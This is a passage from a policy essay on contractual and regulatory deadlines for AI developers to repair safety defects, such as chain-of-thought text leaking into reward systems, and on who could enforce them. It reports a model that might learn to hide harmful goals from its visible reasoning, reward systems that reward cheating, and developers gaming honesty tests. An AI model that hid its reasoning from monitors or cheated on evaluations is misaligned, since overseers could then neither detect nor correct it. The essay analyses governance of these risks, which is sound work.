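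The specimen clause creates a version of this problem. An engineer who reports a leak the day before a launch will delay the launch, so colleagues may suggest looking into the leak next week instead.

The best reply is to leave as little as possible to judgement. A program can check whether text reached a reward system, whereas people have to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI has already built a detector for text that reaches a reward system. If the detector covers every training run and sends its results straight to the checker, no manager has to declare a leak. The enforcer can also waive penalties for leaks that a developer reports promptly and impose them only for leaks it conceals.

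This works less well for a defect such as dishonesty, where people can disagree about whether the model has it, so an outsider would have to help decide. Outside evaluators have contradicted a developer before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion.

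#### A hurried repair causes a new fault

In November 2026, a string of outages hit large American organisations while many were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft's security release that month addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Installing a fix before testing it fully can break a system, but waiting for the tests leaves the system exposed for longer.

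The outages are only modest evidence that deadlines cause bad repairs. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed urgent patching for the failure of a classified network at the National Security Agency, but the agency described the work as routine maintenance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked.

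AI developers still face this risk, because an engineer in a hurry might remove so much from the reward system's input that it no longer showed what the model did, and the system would then reward cheating. The clause therefore requires a check for cheating before a defect can be closed. A developer that runs out of time can also stop training without cutting off its customers, whereas an organisation that takes a network offline disrupts everyone who uses it.

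Observer describes another cause of bad repairs. The same staff have to handle security fixes, existing projects and new AI work, and each has a sponsor who wants it done first. Naming a manager will achieve little unless that manager can postpone other work.

#### The developer games the closure test

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher recounts that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That could be a coincidence, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that scores just inside a public limit has become more honest or only better at the test.

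A developer can also dispute what the wording requires. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No independent party could settle the dispute before the release.

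Under the sample clause, the enforcer would decide whether the defect has been fixed. The checker picks the test episodes after the developer says it has finished, so the developer can't prepare for particular ones. The record of the defect's closure should also include any failed attempts.

Karnofsky adds that people tend to satisfy only the letter of a requirement they think unreasonable. The specimen clause is less likely to seem unreasonable, because developers already say they want to keep chains of thought away from their reward systems. A clause that demanded weeks of work for little benefit would invite gaming however carefully it was drafted.

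#### Rivals escape the cost

A developer that is alone in accepting the clause may lose customers to one that doesn't accept it. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Gallagher, who is much more critical of Anthropic, agrees that the company's old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

The original idea for these policies included an escape clause that let a company carry on if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that carrying on was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone. Rivals might instead learn that a company can drop its commitments when they become inconvenient.

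It is better to keep the burden of a repair deadline small and spread it across competing developers. Karnofsky was worried about pauses that could last for years. A developer that fixes a leak on time spends a few weeks of staff time and may postpone a launch by up to two weeks, though retraining affected models could cost far more. Developers could agree that the clause binds them only once their main rivals have signed, but then one rival's refusal would leave them all unbound. A law, or a large customer that sets the same terms for every supplier, would not depend on such an agreement.

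### Defects with no known repair

A deadline can speed up work that people already know how to do. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy made its models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses because the goal was ambitious but achievable. Many departments had to cooperate, and they knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. The policy also implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without something close to a pause. Staff could only make long-shot attempts, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

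Many behavioural defects fall into this category. Anthropic describes its efforts to find and correct misaligned behaviour as "unsettled science". Even the defect in the specimen clause is only partly repairable, because engineers can stop the leak but may be unable to show that an affected model is undamaged.

Redwood Research gives an example based on OpenAI's error. Suppose a model mentions harmful goals in 0.1% of the episodes with faulty scoring, and receives a lower score each time. Since 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes had the fault, this would happen in 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes. The model might learn to stop mentioning those goals while its general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research thinks this kind of damage is unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 3%, but OpenAI's published tests could not rule it out. Rewarding a model's visible answers can also change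 its chain of thought, even if the reward system never sees the reasoning.

If nobody knows how to repair a defect, a clause can require only that the developer put the system in its safe state or state that it accepts the risk for a limited time. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after all practical measures "residual risk". Feakins and colleagues explain that a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under the British principle they describe, an organisation may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

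For an affected AI model, the acceptance could last 90 days and record the defect, the missing evidence, the interim measures in place and who approved it. It should end early if the developer gives the model new abilities or access. Someone outside the company should also have to approve it, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. Feakins and colleagues include regulators and users among those who should decide how much residual risk to tolerate.

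The hardest cases are those in which nobody can show that the risk is low or high, as with Claude Opus 4. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after the model's release and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A clause that always required the safe state would have kept the model off the market that whole time. Anthropic released it with extra protections, much as a time-limited acceptance would allow, but without an expiry date or an outside approver.

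An acceptance can turn into a permanent exemption if someone renews it automatically, as NASA's managers did with their launch waivers. Each renewal should require new evidence, such as results from monitoring or a better test, and the enforcer has to be prepared to refuse the renewal.

### Who could enforce it

| Enforcer | What it can do when a deadline passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Fine the developer or order it to stop | No US agency licenses frontier models |
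| Court | Award damages or order a repair | Slow, and usually acts after harm |
| Insurer | Raise the premium or refuse cover | Cannot stop training |
| Customer | Withhold payment or end the contract | May want the product too much to insist |
| Board committee | Stop the work immediately | Belongs to the company it has to restrain |

A board committee has the best access and could act within hours, but boards do not always use their powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi. Boards across the industry also have little internal support. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

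Insurers have a financial reason to care whether defects are fixed, because they pay for accidents. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they govern themselves, beyond minimum compliance. An AI insurer could demand proof that defects have been fixed before renewing a policy. However, it would struggle to price the risk from a damaged chain of thought, which causes no loss by itself but makes other failures harder to notice. Insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

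A court has more power than an insurer, but a claimant would have to prove that the unrepaired defect caused the harm, which would be difficult for the specimen defect. If a contract or law sets a fixed date, the claimant has to show only that the developer missed it.

Government purchasing looks like the most practical place to start in the US. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public contracts, and an agency could add a repair clause without waiting for Congress. It could set the same terms for every bidder, which would make it harder for rivals to avoid the burden. An agency that urgently wants a model might waive the deadline, so the contract could allow only a separate office to grant extensions. The clause would still not bind developers that don't sell to the government.

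Only a regulator could bind that developer, though it would not need to write every technical test itself. Gallagher describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. If developers could choose among those bodies, they might pick the most lenient, so the regulator would need the power to revoke licences. It would also have to decide itself whether to extend a deadline.
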